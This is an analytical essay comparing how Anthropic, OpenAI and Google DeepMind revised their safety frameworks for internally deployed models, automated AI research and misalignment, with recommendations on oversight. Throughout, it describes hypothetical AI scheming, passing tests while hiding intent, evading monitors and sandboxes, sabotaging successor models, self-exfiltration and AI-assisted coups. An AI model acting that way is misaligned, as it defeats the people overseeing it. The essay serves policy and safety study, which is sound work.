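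The evidence that AI could help with a coup is much weaker than the evidence about theft. Davidson and colleagues say that the danger depends on AI far more advanced than any that existed in April 2025. Models could already deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and nobody could have slipped a secret loyalty into a major model without a lot of technical work that coworkers would probably notice. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined median forecast for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition, while several company leaders expected it within about a decade or much sooner. They argue that preparation should start anyway, because the protections must be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

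The early steps looked less remote a year later. The America First Policy Institute reports that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code in the second quarter of 2026. It is now easy to imagine AI taking over most of the work of Anthropic's engineers, who are the main check on a dishonest executive, though this does not mean that the company could do without them.

A leader who planned to seize power could remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues concede this but argue that one person cannot remove all of them. For example, an executive has no authority to end government oversight. Safeguards may also keep an easy opportunity from arising, and many people who would take power if it were easy would not set out to seize it.

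Their recommendations to developers follow from the scenario:

- Train models to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.
- Have several independent groups test whether the models follow these rules.
- Audit the models, their training data and the code used to train them for secret loyalties.
- Make security strong enough to stop senior executives, as well as outsiders, from getting unauthorised access to models without safeguards.
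- Share information about what the models can do and how the company is using its computing power.
- Give several independent parties access to the most powerful capabilities.

The authors want governments to make these measures compulsory through laws and contracts, and to hire enough technical experts to oversee the companies.

### The demands

Taken together, the four groups asked AI developers to do nine things:

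1. **Test before wide internal use.** Forecast what a model will be able to do, and test it for dangerous capabilities and scheming before most staff can use it.
2. **Protect the weights early.** Secure existing models before training more powerful ones, including against people inside the company.
3. **Limit and monitor staff access.** Decide who may use a model and for what purposes, and watch for misuse.
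4. **Monitor and audit the models.** Look for sabotage, attempts to escape and secret loyalties, especially when models help to build their successors.
5. **Make someone responsible for internal deployment.** Have an oversight body within the company review decisions to use a model internally.
6. **Tell a government.** Report on the most capable internal models, allow official tests during development and agree on emergency plans.
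7. **Publish policies for internal use.** Explain how the company makes decisions about unreleased models, and protect employees who report violations.
8. **Admit outside reviewers.** Let independent experts examine the models and the safeguards.
9. **Share access.** Make sure that no small group is alone in being able to use the most powerful models.

Some of these demands conflict. Restricting access to a model makes theft and misuse harder, but it can also concentrate power. Davidson and colleagues expect that an executive who wanted sole control of a model might give security as the reason. A company could reduce the conflict by limiting what any one person can do with a model while ensuring that people who do not answer to the same executive can inspect it.

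Reporting to a government in confidence would also avoid alerting thieves to a new model. But Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. If officials were the only outsiders who knew about a company's best model, the public would depend on their honesty as well as the company's, which is a good reason to want independent reviewers too.

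## March to May 2025: Anthropic and OpenAI define thresholds for automated AI research

While outside researchers were calling for rules on unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI revised their frameworks. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April. Each company now had a lower threshold for AI that does much of a researcher's work and a higher one for AI that speeds up progress as a whole, but their safeguards for these thresholds were quite different. In May, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its lower threshold.

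### Anthropic's two thresholds

RSP 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could cross in either of two ways. Anthropic now made each a separate threshold. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard. (The threshold numbers do not match the safety level numbers.) It also promised an "affirmative case", in effect a safety case about misalignment, that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The evidence could concern the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

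AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic thought the threshold might need even stronger security, and expected to require an affirmative case for it too. But Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, and promised only to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In the same revision, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into such levels.

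Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The simplest way to do this was to show that the model had not reached the 2024 checkpoint for software engineering tasks. Once models passed that checkpoint, Anthropic would have to judge directly whether they could replace an entry-level researcher, which is much harder to test.

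### How the split changed the lower threshold

RSP 2.0 had also set ASL-3 security as the minimum for a model that could automate entry-level research. But Anthropic had expected to require protection against states as well, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". The word "especially" implies that it expected this for entry-level automation too, though with less confidence. Version 2.1 made protection against states a firm minimum at AI R&D-5 and dropped the expectation of it at AI R&D-4, the lower level, where ASL-3 security remained the minimum.

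Anthropic committed to producing an affirmative case on misalignment, which in 2024 it had only expected to need. The new text was less demanding about the quality of the case, as it no longer described it as "strong" or "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation".

Anthropic listed seven criteria for meeting the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and four for the ASL-3 Security Standard, but it gave only the kinds of evidence an affirmative case might include, so it is hard to say what would have been good enough. It also set no explicit deadline for the case. The case was listed among the Required Safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic had to finish it before deploying the model, and Anthropic's rules covered deployment to its own employees. But the rule for pausing training mentioned only security, so a missing affirmative case would apparently not have stopped Anthropic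 from training an even more capable model.

The definition also became looser. In 2024, Anthropic said it would assess whether a model could automate entry-level work by its "performance on representative tasks". The detailed definition in force by May 2025 omitted this phrase. Anthropic could then use better evidence than test tasks, such as how its researchers used a model, but outsiders had a less specific commitment to hold the company to.

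The revision made the lower threshold's requirements stricter about misalignment and less strict about theft. Anthropic later described the update as minor. That seems to understate the change, since the update included its first firm promise to justify how it handles misalignment in a model that could do AI research.

### The difficulty of measuring acceleration

Anthropic still defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, or an effective scaleup of about 1,000 times in a year, a definition it reworded in 2026. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) had identified several problems with this measure when it first appeared. Researchers cannot observe effective compute directly, so they infer it from models' test scores, and the results are noisy. Also, by the time a company has measured a scaleup of 1,000 times over the past year, progress is probably even faster.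 The definition partly allowed for this delay, since Anthropic could also act on a projected scaleup, but projections involve more guesswork.

Stein-Perlman's third point was that AI would have to speed up research by much more than a factor of two. Of the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic had estimated, more computing power accounted for a factor of 4.2 and better methods for the remaining 8.4. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, better methods would have to contribute a factor of about 292 (1,225 ÷ 4.2) to reach the threshold. That is about 2.7 years of normal improvement in methods in a single year (8.4^2.7 ≈ 292). A company could be improving its methods at twice the normal rate, a remarkable change, and still be well short of AI R&D-5, with ASL-3 as the binding security requirement.

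### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the December 2023 beta and was the framework's first update, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. OpenAI kept the High and Critical grades but dropped Low and Medium, which it said had played no practical role. It also split up the old model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", for which OpenAI measures models against thresholds and prepares safeguards. The other two are cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

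A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The late sign is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 might take just four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

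OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal speed is closer to Anthropic's doubling than it sounds, because OpenAI counted only several months and Anthropic a whole year. Three months at five times the normal speed would bring 15 months of progress. Another nine months at normal speed would make 24 months of progress in a year, which is Anthropic's doubling. So if AI sped up OpenAI's research that much for longer than three months, the company would probably pass Anthropic's higher threshold before or around the time it passed its own. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used average progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

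#### What each level requires

At Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it planned to release the model. This was a much stronger response than Anthropic's at AI R&D-5, which allowed work to continue if the required protections were in place. The wording leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI's safeguards requirement covered all use by staff. The relevant heading was "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but the text beneath required safeguards only "during development". That would surely include using a model to build its successor, but it might not include using it to write the company's accounting software.

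At the High level for self-improvement, the only requirement in the table of thresholds is security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. OpenAI described this level as a milestone suggesting that self-improvement might be starting to accelerate. It said that by then it would need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security required at the Critical level.

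That is a reasonable purpose for an early threshold, but the requirement only partly serves it. Security controls do little to prevent sabotage by a model that already has permission to work on the company's code. A model must work throughout the company to have an effect like giving every researcher an assistant, so the definition of High describes large-scale internal deployment. Yet OpenAI did not directly require any safeguards against misalignment for High.

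The new rule was also weaker in one respect than the 2023 beta, which prohibited OpenAI from releasing a model that was still High in autonomy after safeguards. OpenAI could now apparently release such a model if security was strong enough, although a general rule still required it to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment.

#### Agents used only inside the company

OpenAI did extend the framework to some models it had no plans to release. The framework now covered any agentic system that was a substantial advance on existing AI, "including significant agents deployed only internally". OpenAI tests every covered system before deployment, so it would have to test such an agent before staff began using it widely. This was the clearest answer yet to the complaint that the beta's deployment rules covered only public releases.

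But the framework left much to judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would decide whether it covered a borderline system. The beta had called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, whereas under the new version OpenAI would test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release.

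### Misalignment safeguards through the cybersecurity category

OpenAI put its main rule on misaligned models inside the company under cybersecurity. A model is High in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, OpenAI required its High standard of security, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but it did not define "large-scale".

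Hacking is linked to misalignment because a model could use these skills against OpenAI. In the column on risks, OpenAI warned about models that could get around its technical controls, such as monitoring or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software). Such a model could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. OpenAI made this warning conditional on the model also having a "Long-range Autonomy capability", which it defined as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a human directing it.

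Suppose a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI wants its engineers to use it across the company. If the condition only describes one way harm could happen, OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards before it proceeds. If the condition limits the requirement, OpenAI needs them only if the model can also act autonomously for long periods. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 centred on this ambiguity.

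The text gives some support to both readings. OpenAI chooses safeguards by working out how the associated risk could arise, so if the risk requires autonomy, a model that lacks autonomy may need no safeguards against that risk. But OpenAI states the requirement without conditions. It also listed "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it could use to show that its misalignment safeguards were sufficient, and that claim would be of little use if the requirement applied only to models already found to be autonomous. The more natural reading is therefore that OpenAI must address misalignment for every model that is High in cybersecurity, and that it may do so by showing that the model is not autonomous enough to cause the harm. Under the other reading, OpenAI could assume that the requirement does not apply, without presenting evidence.

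Long-range autonomy could also bring self-improvement under the misalignment rules. It was one of five "Research Categories", which OpenAI studied but did not yet consider ready for thresholds. OpenAI's "potential response" to a model with this capability was to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if the model also had "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", which included self-improvement. But OpenAI had no defined threshold for deciding that a model had long-range autonomy, and it did not yet know how to measure this capability rigorously.

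### Stein-Perlman's assessment

Stein-Perlman, who had criticised DeepMind's first framework, gave OpenAI's revision a mixed review in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). The beta version had only one sentence on alignment, which Stein-Perlman called "very frustrating" because OpenAI did not explain how it would tell whether a model complied. The new version prominently included the risk of misalignment during internal deployment. Stein-Perlman thought its structure made more sense and approved of its covering agents used only internally.

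Stein-Perlman's main objection about scope was that only cybersecurity capability clearly triggered the misalignment safeguards. In footnotes, Stein-Perlman said it was unclear whether even that was enough without long-range autonomy, and tentatively wished that High capability in self-improvement would trigger the safeguards too. Stein-Perlman thought the High threshold for self-improvement was low enough, since models below it were not frightening in this respect, but objected that too little happened when a model reached it.

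The review was harsher about the evidence OpenAI would accept. An appendix listed five claims that could support the safety of a potentially misaligned model:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It reliably acts on human values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
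- Restricted permissions and sealed-off systems prevent it from doing the harm.

OpenAI had to address every plausible known way the harm could occur, but one of these claims could be enough for each. Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the claims on values and instructions, because OpenAI proposed to support them largely by watching how models behaved, for example by looking for signs of misalignment in tests or in the record of earlier models. A scheming model could behave well in tests and cause harm so rarely that nobody noticed until it was in use. Stein-Perlman thought the claims about detection and restriction were more promising, but expected OpenAI's tests of them to have serious flaws.

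This objection is convincing, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a model that may recognise the test. It is better to check whether the company would catch a model that did misbehave. OpenAI's own appendix suggested a good way to do this, in which testers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or play the part of one, and see whether the monitors catch it. But OpenAI treated all its suggestions as illustrations, so it was free to rely on weaker tests.

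OpenAI also did not specify how confident it had to be. The standard was to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so readers cannot tell from it what High requires. The security appendix consisted mainly of general principles, such as limiting access to what people need for their jobs. It also did not specify which attackers OpenAI expected to withstand, whereas Anthropic's policy included such a list.

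OpenAI promised to publish its test results for the Tracked Categories, but Stein-Perlman noticed that the promise did not cover long-range autonomy, so outsiders might not learn whether the most important condition applied.

Stein-Perlman generally distrusted OpenAI and expected its leaders to do what they wanted, whatever the company's committees thought. The framework gives some grounds for this concern, because the Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, though a board committee could review that decision and the board could reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate and informed the board before proceeding. Neither company needed an outsider's approval for its argument about misalignment.

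### OpenAI's reasons for the change

In the framework, OpenAI gave four general reasons for the revision. First, AI was about to become capable enough to create real risks of severe harm, so the company had to plan safeguards as well as measure models. Second, it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Third, more companies were building advanced AI, so it was important for OpenAI to share its latest thinking. Fourth, it had learned from its own experience and from others, including Anthropic, whose policy had a similar system of reports.

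OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that better reasoning methods could improve a model without a major new training run. This helps explain why OpenAI relied less on fixed amounts of computing power to decide when to test models.

OpenAI separated self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy because it could accelerate AI capabilities rapidly and in ways that were hard to track. The consequences could be severe, hard to predict and possibly irreversible. OpenAI thought that how long-range autonomy or self-replication might cause harm was not yet understood well enough to treat them the same way. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that signs of models hiding their abilities or behaving differently in tests were "very much early glimmers" that the company wanted to understand.

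These reasons explain the new categories better than they explain the rules for High self-improvement. OpenAI did not say why it required misalignment safeguards for hacking ability but not for research ability. One possible reason, based on the risk column, is that a model skilled at hacking is more likely to defeat the controls on it. That is a good reason to include cybersecurity, but it doesn't justify leaving out self-improvement, because a model that researchers have asked to prepare training data could damage its successor without breaking out of a sandbox.

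### Anthropic narrows its security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about employees who might steal model weights. In version 2.1, it had promised to reduce "most insider risk" under the ASL-3 Security Standard and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it excluded all "sophisticated" insiders as well.

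The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard still required protection against "basic" insiders, who had no such access and could not request it. It therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did not publish how many employees were in this group.

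Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 standards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. There is no public proof that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one, though the timing raises that suspicion.

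#### Anthropic's argument about theft

Anthropic justified the exclusion separately for weapons and for AI research. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. That was more likely if someone found a "universal jailbreak", a way of reliably getting past a model's protections, than if one of a few employees stole the weights. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic argued that the danger generally involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than theft.

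The argument about research is partly right. Preventing employees from stealing the weights would not stop a misaligned model from damaging Anthropic's code from within, and the affirmative case addresses that danger more directly than securing the weights does. No model had crossed AI R&D-4 at the time, so the exclusion did not immediately weaken protection for a model that Anthropic considered able to automate research.

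Such a model could also be dangerous if stolen. A thief with enough computing power could run many copies of it to speed up the research of a less careful company or a hostile government. Anthropic recognised this danger at AI R&D-5, where it required protection against states, but theft would already matter below that threshold. The ASL-3 standard had to be adequate for every model between the two thresholds, including one just short of doubling the world's rate of AI progress. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had expected that even the lower threshold might need protection against states.

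The argument also sits awkwardly with Anthropic's own rule, which requires a security standard meant to prevent theft at the AI R&D-4 threshold. That requirement would be odd if theft hardly mattered at that level. If theft does matter enough to require the standard, it is odd to leave out the employees with the easiest access.

A model that does research inside Anthropic may also resemble a sophisticated insider. It might need access to the systems that process weights, and if it were misaligned, it could use that access to copy itself elsewhere or alter another model. Controls designed to stop a dishonest engineer could stop the model too, so the danger of internal sabotage is a reason to keep strong controls on insiders even if nobody expects an employee to steal anything.

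Anthropic did have some controls of this kind. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit means a thief would take longer to copy them and be more likely to get caught. These measures make theft harder for an insider whether or not the standard requires them, so the change to the footnote may have had less effect on security than on what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic also remained responsible for stopping criminal groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account.

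Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument that models at AI R&D-4 need more than protection against theft, but it gives little reason to reduce that protection.

### The thresholds compared

The table gives the rules in force after Anthropic's May 2025 change. "Reach" means the stage or kind of use that a safeguard applies to.

| Trigger | Consequence | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4: fully automates entry-level, remote-only research work at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment | Security covers stored models and training, but not theft by insiders with access to systems that process weights; no explicit deadline for the affirmative case |
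| Anthropic, AI R&D-5: two years of AI progress in one | At least ASL-4 security, not yet written; affirmative case expected | Security covers stored models, including protection against theft by states |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement: like a mid-career engineer assistant for every researcher | High security controls | From development onward; no direct requirement for misalignment safeguards in staff use |
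| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement: a superhuman research agent, or model generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity: removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High security controls, plus safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, possibly only with long-range autonomy |
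| OpenAI, long-range autonomy plus High or Critical in any Tracked Category | A misalignment safeguards report, as a "potential response" | Not specified |

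## February 2025 to April 2026: Google DeepMind brings internal deployment into its safety reviews

Google DeepMind revised its thresholds for automated AI research while Anthropic and OpenAI were defining theirs. It published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Under version 2.0, a company body had to approve a dangerous model only before public release. By version 3.1, it also had to approve certain uses by Google's own staff.

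### Version 2.0: approval only before a public release

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after METR argued that tests at launch come too late. The company thanked METR and Apollo Research, among others, for their input. The new version had two Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research. A model reached the "uplift" level if it could make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024 (for example, twice as fast), or already had. It reached the "autonomy" level if it could fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people using AI tools.

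The doubling is nearly as high a bar as version 1.0's example of significant acceleration, which was a tripling of algorithmic progress. The doubling applied to AI progress as a whole, and by Anthropic's growth estimates, that would take about 2.7 times the normal rate of algorithmic progress.

DeepMind also replaced version 1.0's four levels of deployment safeguards with a single process for every model that reached a Critical Capability Level. The company would develop safeguards, write a safety case and submit it to a corporate governance body. This fixed a serious weakness of version 1.0, which had not linked its thresholds to particular deployment safeguards.

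Google DeepMind required approval only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. Staff could use the model without approval, and so could customers in a restricted preview. Version 1.0 had mentioned monitoring large internal deployments, but DeepMind removed that passage and did not replace it with anything about staff use. It still classed research automation as a misuse risk, so the main safeguard inside the company was protecting the model's weights.

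#### The section on deceptive alignment

Version 2.0 came closest to covering staff use in a new section on "deceptive alignment", DeepMind's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The section set two levels of instrumental reasoning, which is the ability to reason about ways to reach a goal. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of control without further safeguards. The safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought in "high-stakes deployments". At Level 2, DeepMind cannot rule out the danger even with monitoring, and it was still researching what to do.

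DeepMind did not specify whether high-stakes deployments included internal ones. The monitor's purpose suggests they did, since a model trying to escape control would have some of its best opportunities inside the company. But a DeepMind employee had explained the year before that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text specified otherwise.

The section did include a demanding standard of proof. A developer could argue that a model was incapable of substantially undermining human control. Once a model was capable of this, Google DeepMind thought the developer should show that its monitoring would catch the model even if it were trying to do harm, and test this in red-team exercises called "control evaluations". This is better than relying on a model's good behaviour in tests, which was Stein-Perlman's main worry about OpenAI's framework. But DeepMind presented this standard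 as a recommendation to AI developers in general, and it does not mention control evaluations in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

### Version 3.0: large-scale internal deployment

In version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, DeepMind required approval for some internal deployments. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that models at the research levels could cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse. Such a model might act without being directed to, and the company would probably build it into AI development and deployment. DeepMind therefore extended its safety case reviews, which it had been doing before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of these models.

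The extension applied only to the research levels. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needed an approved safety case before an external launch, but not before staff used it. Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite approach in October 2024, when its controls on staff use clearly covered dangerous weapons knowledge but not automated research. DeepMind's approach is better suited to the danger of sabotage, but it leaves insider misuse to ordinary company controls.

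DeepMind also rewrote the research levels and took them out of the misuse category. It kept the new definitions in version 3.1.

| Level | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (called "uplift" in 2.0) | The model can speed up AI development, or has done so, and AI progress is substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example double | Google or others have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than "historical rates" | RAND level 3 |
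| Automation (called "autonomy" in 2.0) | The model can automate all of AI research and development at a competitive cost | The model can automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | RAND level 4 |

Without the example of doubling, outsiders have no figure for judging when Google DeepMind has reached the acceleration level. The automation level now depends on what "any team" means, which Google DeepMind did not explain. If automating one team is enough, the level could be much lower than it was, and a model might reach it long before it could run the whole research process. If a model must be able to automate whichever team one picks, the level is about the same. Google DeepMind's recommendation of exceptional security for such a model fits this more demanding reading better.

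#### How the review works

The process in version 3.0 has four steps:

1. DeepMind tests versions of a model, for example when a training run ends. "Early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. For the research levels, DeepMind can also use its own record of progress.
2. The company develops safeguards and writes a safety case. Safeguards can include limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training. The case covers how well they work, how likely misuse or misalignment is, and how the model and others like it have behaved.
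3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the case is adequate. External and large-scale internal deployments go ahead only if it is.
4. DeepMind updates the case if monitoring turns up new evidence, and submits any material changes for another review.

Google DeepMind did not say which team decides whether a model has reached a capability level, or who writes the safety case. The same team could build the safeguards, argue that they work and choose the evidence, in which case the reviewers would be the only check.

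If the reviewers reject the safety case, the deployment should not take place, and DeepMind would presumably improve the safeguards and try again. But the company did not explain what happens to use that is already under way, or who settles a disagreement. In version 2.0, it had said that a response plan might put deployment or further development "on hold" until adequate safeguards were available. DeepMind dropped this from version 3.0 and did not require an approved safety case for further development. Security requirements still applied to development, although DeepMind could depart from its recommended level if, for example, it matched the security of similar models elsewhere.

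#### What the text left open

The most obvious gap was that Google DeepMind did not define "large-scale". It gave no number of users, running copies or chips above which an internal deployment would count as large. OpenAI had used the same term in April, also without defining it. A deployment can be large by one of these measures and small by another. A team of ten could run thousands of copies of an agent to improve training code, while ten thousand employees might use the model only to summarise documents. The small team's use is far more likely to speed up AI research or give a misaligned model a chance to damage its successor.

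It was also unclear whether using a model to build its successor counted as internal deployment, which could need approval, or as further development, which did not. This is the most important kind of internal use for automated research, so the new rule could have little effect if it counted as development.

Version 3.0 also created a timing problem. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the acceleration level based on what it could do. Under version 3.0, someone must already have used it to accelerate AI development. This would most likely happen through large-scale use inside Google, which the review was supposed to precede. DeepMind's assessments cover whether a model "has met or will meet" a level, so it could avoid the problem, but only by predicting the acceleration before it happens. The automation level does not have this problem because it depends on what a model can do.

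DeepMind also tied the timing of its full risk assessment to a new model's first *external* deployment. It promised to do parts of the assessment at various points in development, but not specifically before staff began using the model widely. A company cannot know whether internal use needs approval until it knows whether the model has reached a research level. METR had already asked for tests before wide internal use.

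### Version 3.1: high-risk internal deployment

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 and replaced "large-scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment. A new glossary defines the latter as a release restricted to Google employees, for uses that could enable severe threats, "e.g. building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D". This is a major improvement because the test is now what the model is used for rather than how many people use it. The team of ten in the earlier example would now need approval, and the ten thousand employees summarising documents probably would not. The definition also suggests that DeepMind cannot treat automated research as exempt "further development". The company's list of changes does not mention the new term.

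The wording may still leave a gap for models that Google also sells. Such a model is not "restricted to Google employees", so its use inside the company might not count as an internal deployment. It would have needed approval before its public release, and DeepMind assesses safeguards for both kinds of deployment at that stage. But the reviewers may not foresee all the permissions that the company later gives the model internally.

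DeepMind also tightened its conditions for accepting risk. In version 3.0, it introduced them with "for example", which left room to accept a model on other grounds. It removed those words in version 3.1. But the full assessment is still due only before the first external deployment, so testing still comes too late for internal use.

#### Tracked Capability Levels and misalignment

The other main addition was the Tracked Capability Level, a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". One such level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. The stealth level has almost the same definition as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called that level illustrative and said only that it "may" monitor important internal deployments. Now, once a model reaches the stealth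 level, the company will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal deployments. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

When DeepMind merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one category, it therefore attached conditions to misalignment, which had previously been an exploratory topic without any. The company body now has to approve high-risk internal use of a model at the stealth level, even if the model cannot yet automate research. A model at one of the higher research levels also needs a safety case.

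Two parts of the new arrangement are weaker than before. DeepMind can accept a model at the stealth level without showing that its safeguards work, if it considers the model "very unlikely" to have dangerous tendencies. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a model at this level than about a simpler one. DeepMind also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the level at which monitoring no longer works, without replacing it with a specific threshold. It had not found a solution for such models, but the old level committed it to recognising when it needed one.

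DeepMind also strengthened its protection of model weights. It now aims to prevent unauthorised changes as well as theft. This addresses part of the danger that IAPS called successor sabotage.

### Who gives the approval

Google DeepMind added a short, one-paragraph governance section in version 3.1. The company says that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include escalation procedures.

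*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this section "thin". The reviewer points out that it does not specify who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens if internal teams disagree. The review is favourable overall. The reviewer welcomes the tracked levels because they bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe, and finds the process easier to follow than before.

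The criticism of the governance section is fair, and the framework's history strengthens it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might approve its response plans: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. DeepMind removed these names in version 3.0 and did not restore them in the new section. The company could still specify whether the people who approve a model are independent of those who want to use it, even if it may have good reasons not to publish an organisation chart that could soon change.

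The GovAI reviewer also finds the stealth level "notably vague", because DeepMind does not explain which tests would show that a model had reached it, and thinks it is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. Getting it right matters even more for internal use, since the stealth level is the lowest threshold at which misalignment can lead to a review of what staff do with a model.

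Outsiders have no guaranteed role in this process. DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", and the reviewer would like it to specify when it will consult them and what it will tell them. DeepMind has also not promised to publish its safety cases. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If a safety case passes review, DeepMind could reasonably conclude that it has mitigated the risk. Under its own framework, it could then use the model to automate AI research without telling a government.

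### Evidence about reviews of internal use

Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026. The company's model reports are the most obvious place to look for signs that it has applied the rules on internal use. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out two months after version 3.0. The company still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory then, so only a model at one of the research levels would have required a review of internal use.

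Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses research automation and loss of control, and compares the model with both critical and tracked levels. DeepMind found that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and that people remained involved where AI was automating parts of the work. This suggests that the model was below both research levels. If so, the framework did not require a safety case for using it internally.

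The stealth level could still have required approval. The Argon report includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risk and the assumptions behind it, which resembles the periodic assessment that DeepMind promised for models at this level. But an assessment in a report on a released model does not establish that a company body approved high-risk internal use before it began. To show that, DeepMind would need to give the dates of the approval and the start of the use.

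DeepMind has disclosed more about how it supervises the agents it uses. In June 2026, it published a 35-page plan for controlling agents inside Google's AI research organisation. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the company accepts that it may never fully solve the alignment problem, so it treats agents as potential rogue insiders and surrounds them with several layers of security. Version 2.0 recommended a similar approach, in which safety does not depend on the model's good intentions.

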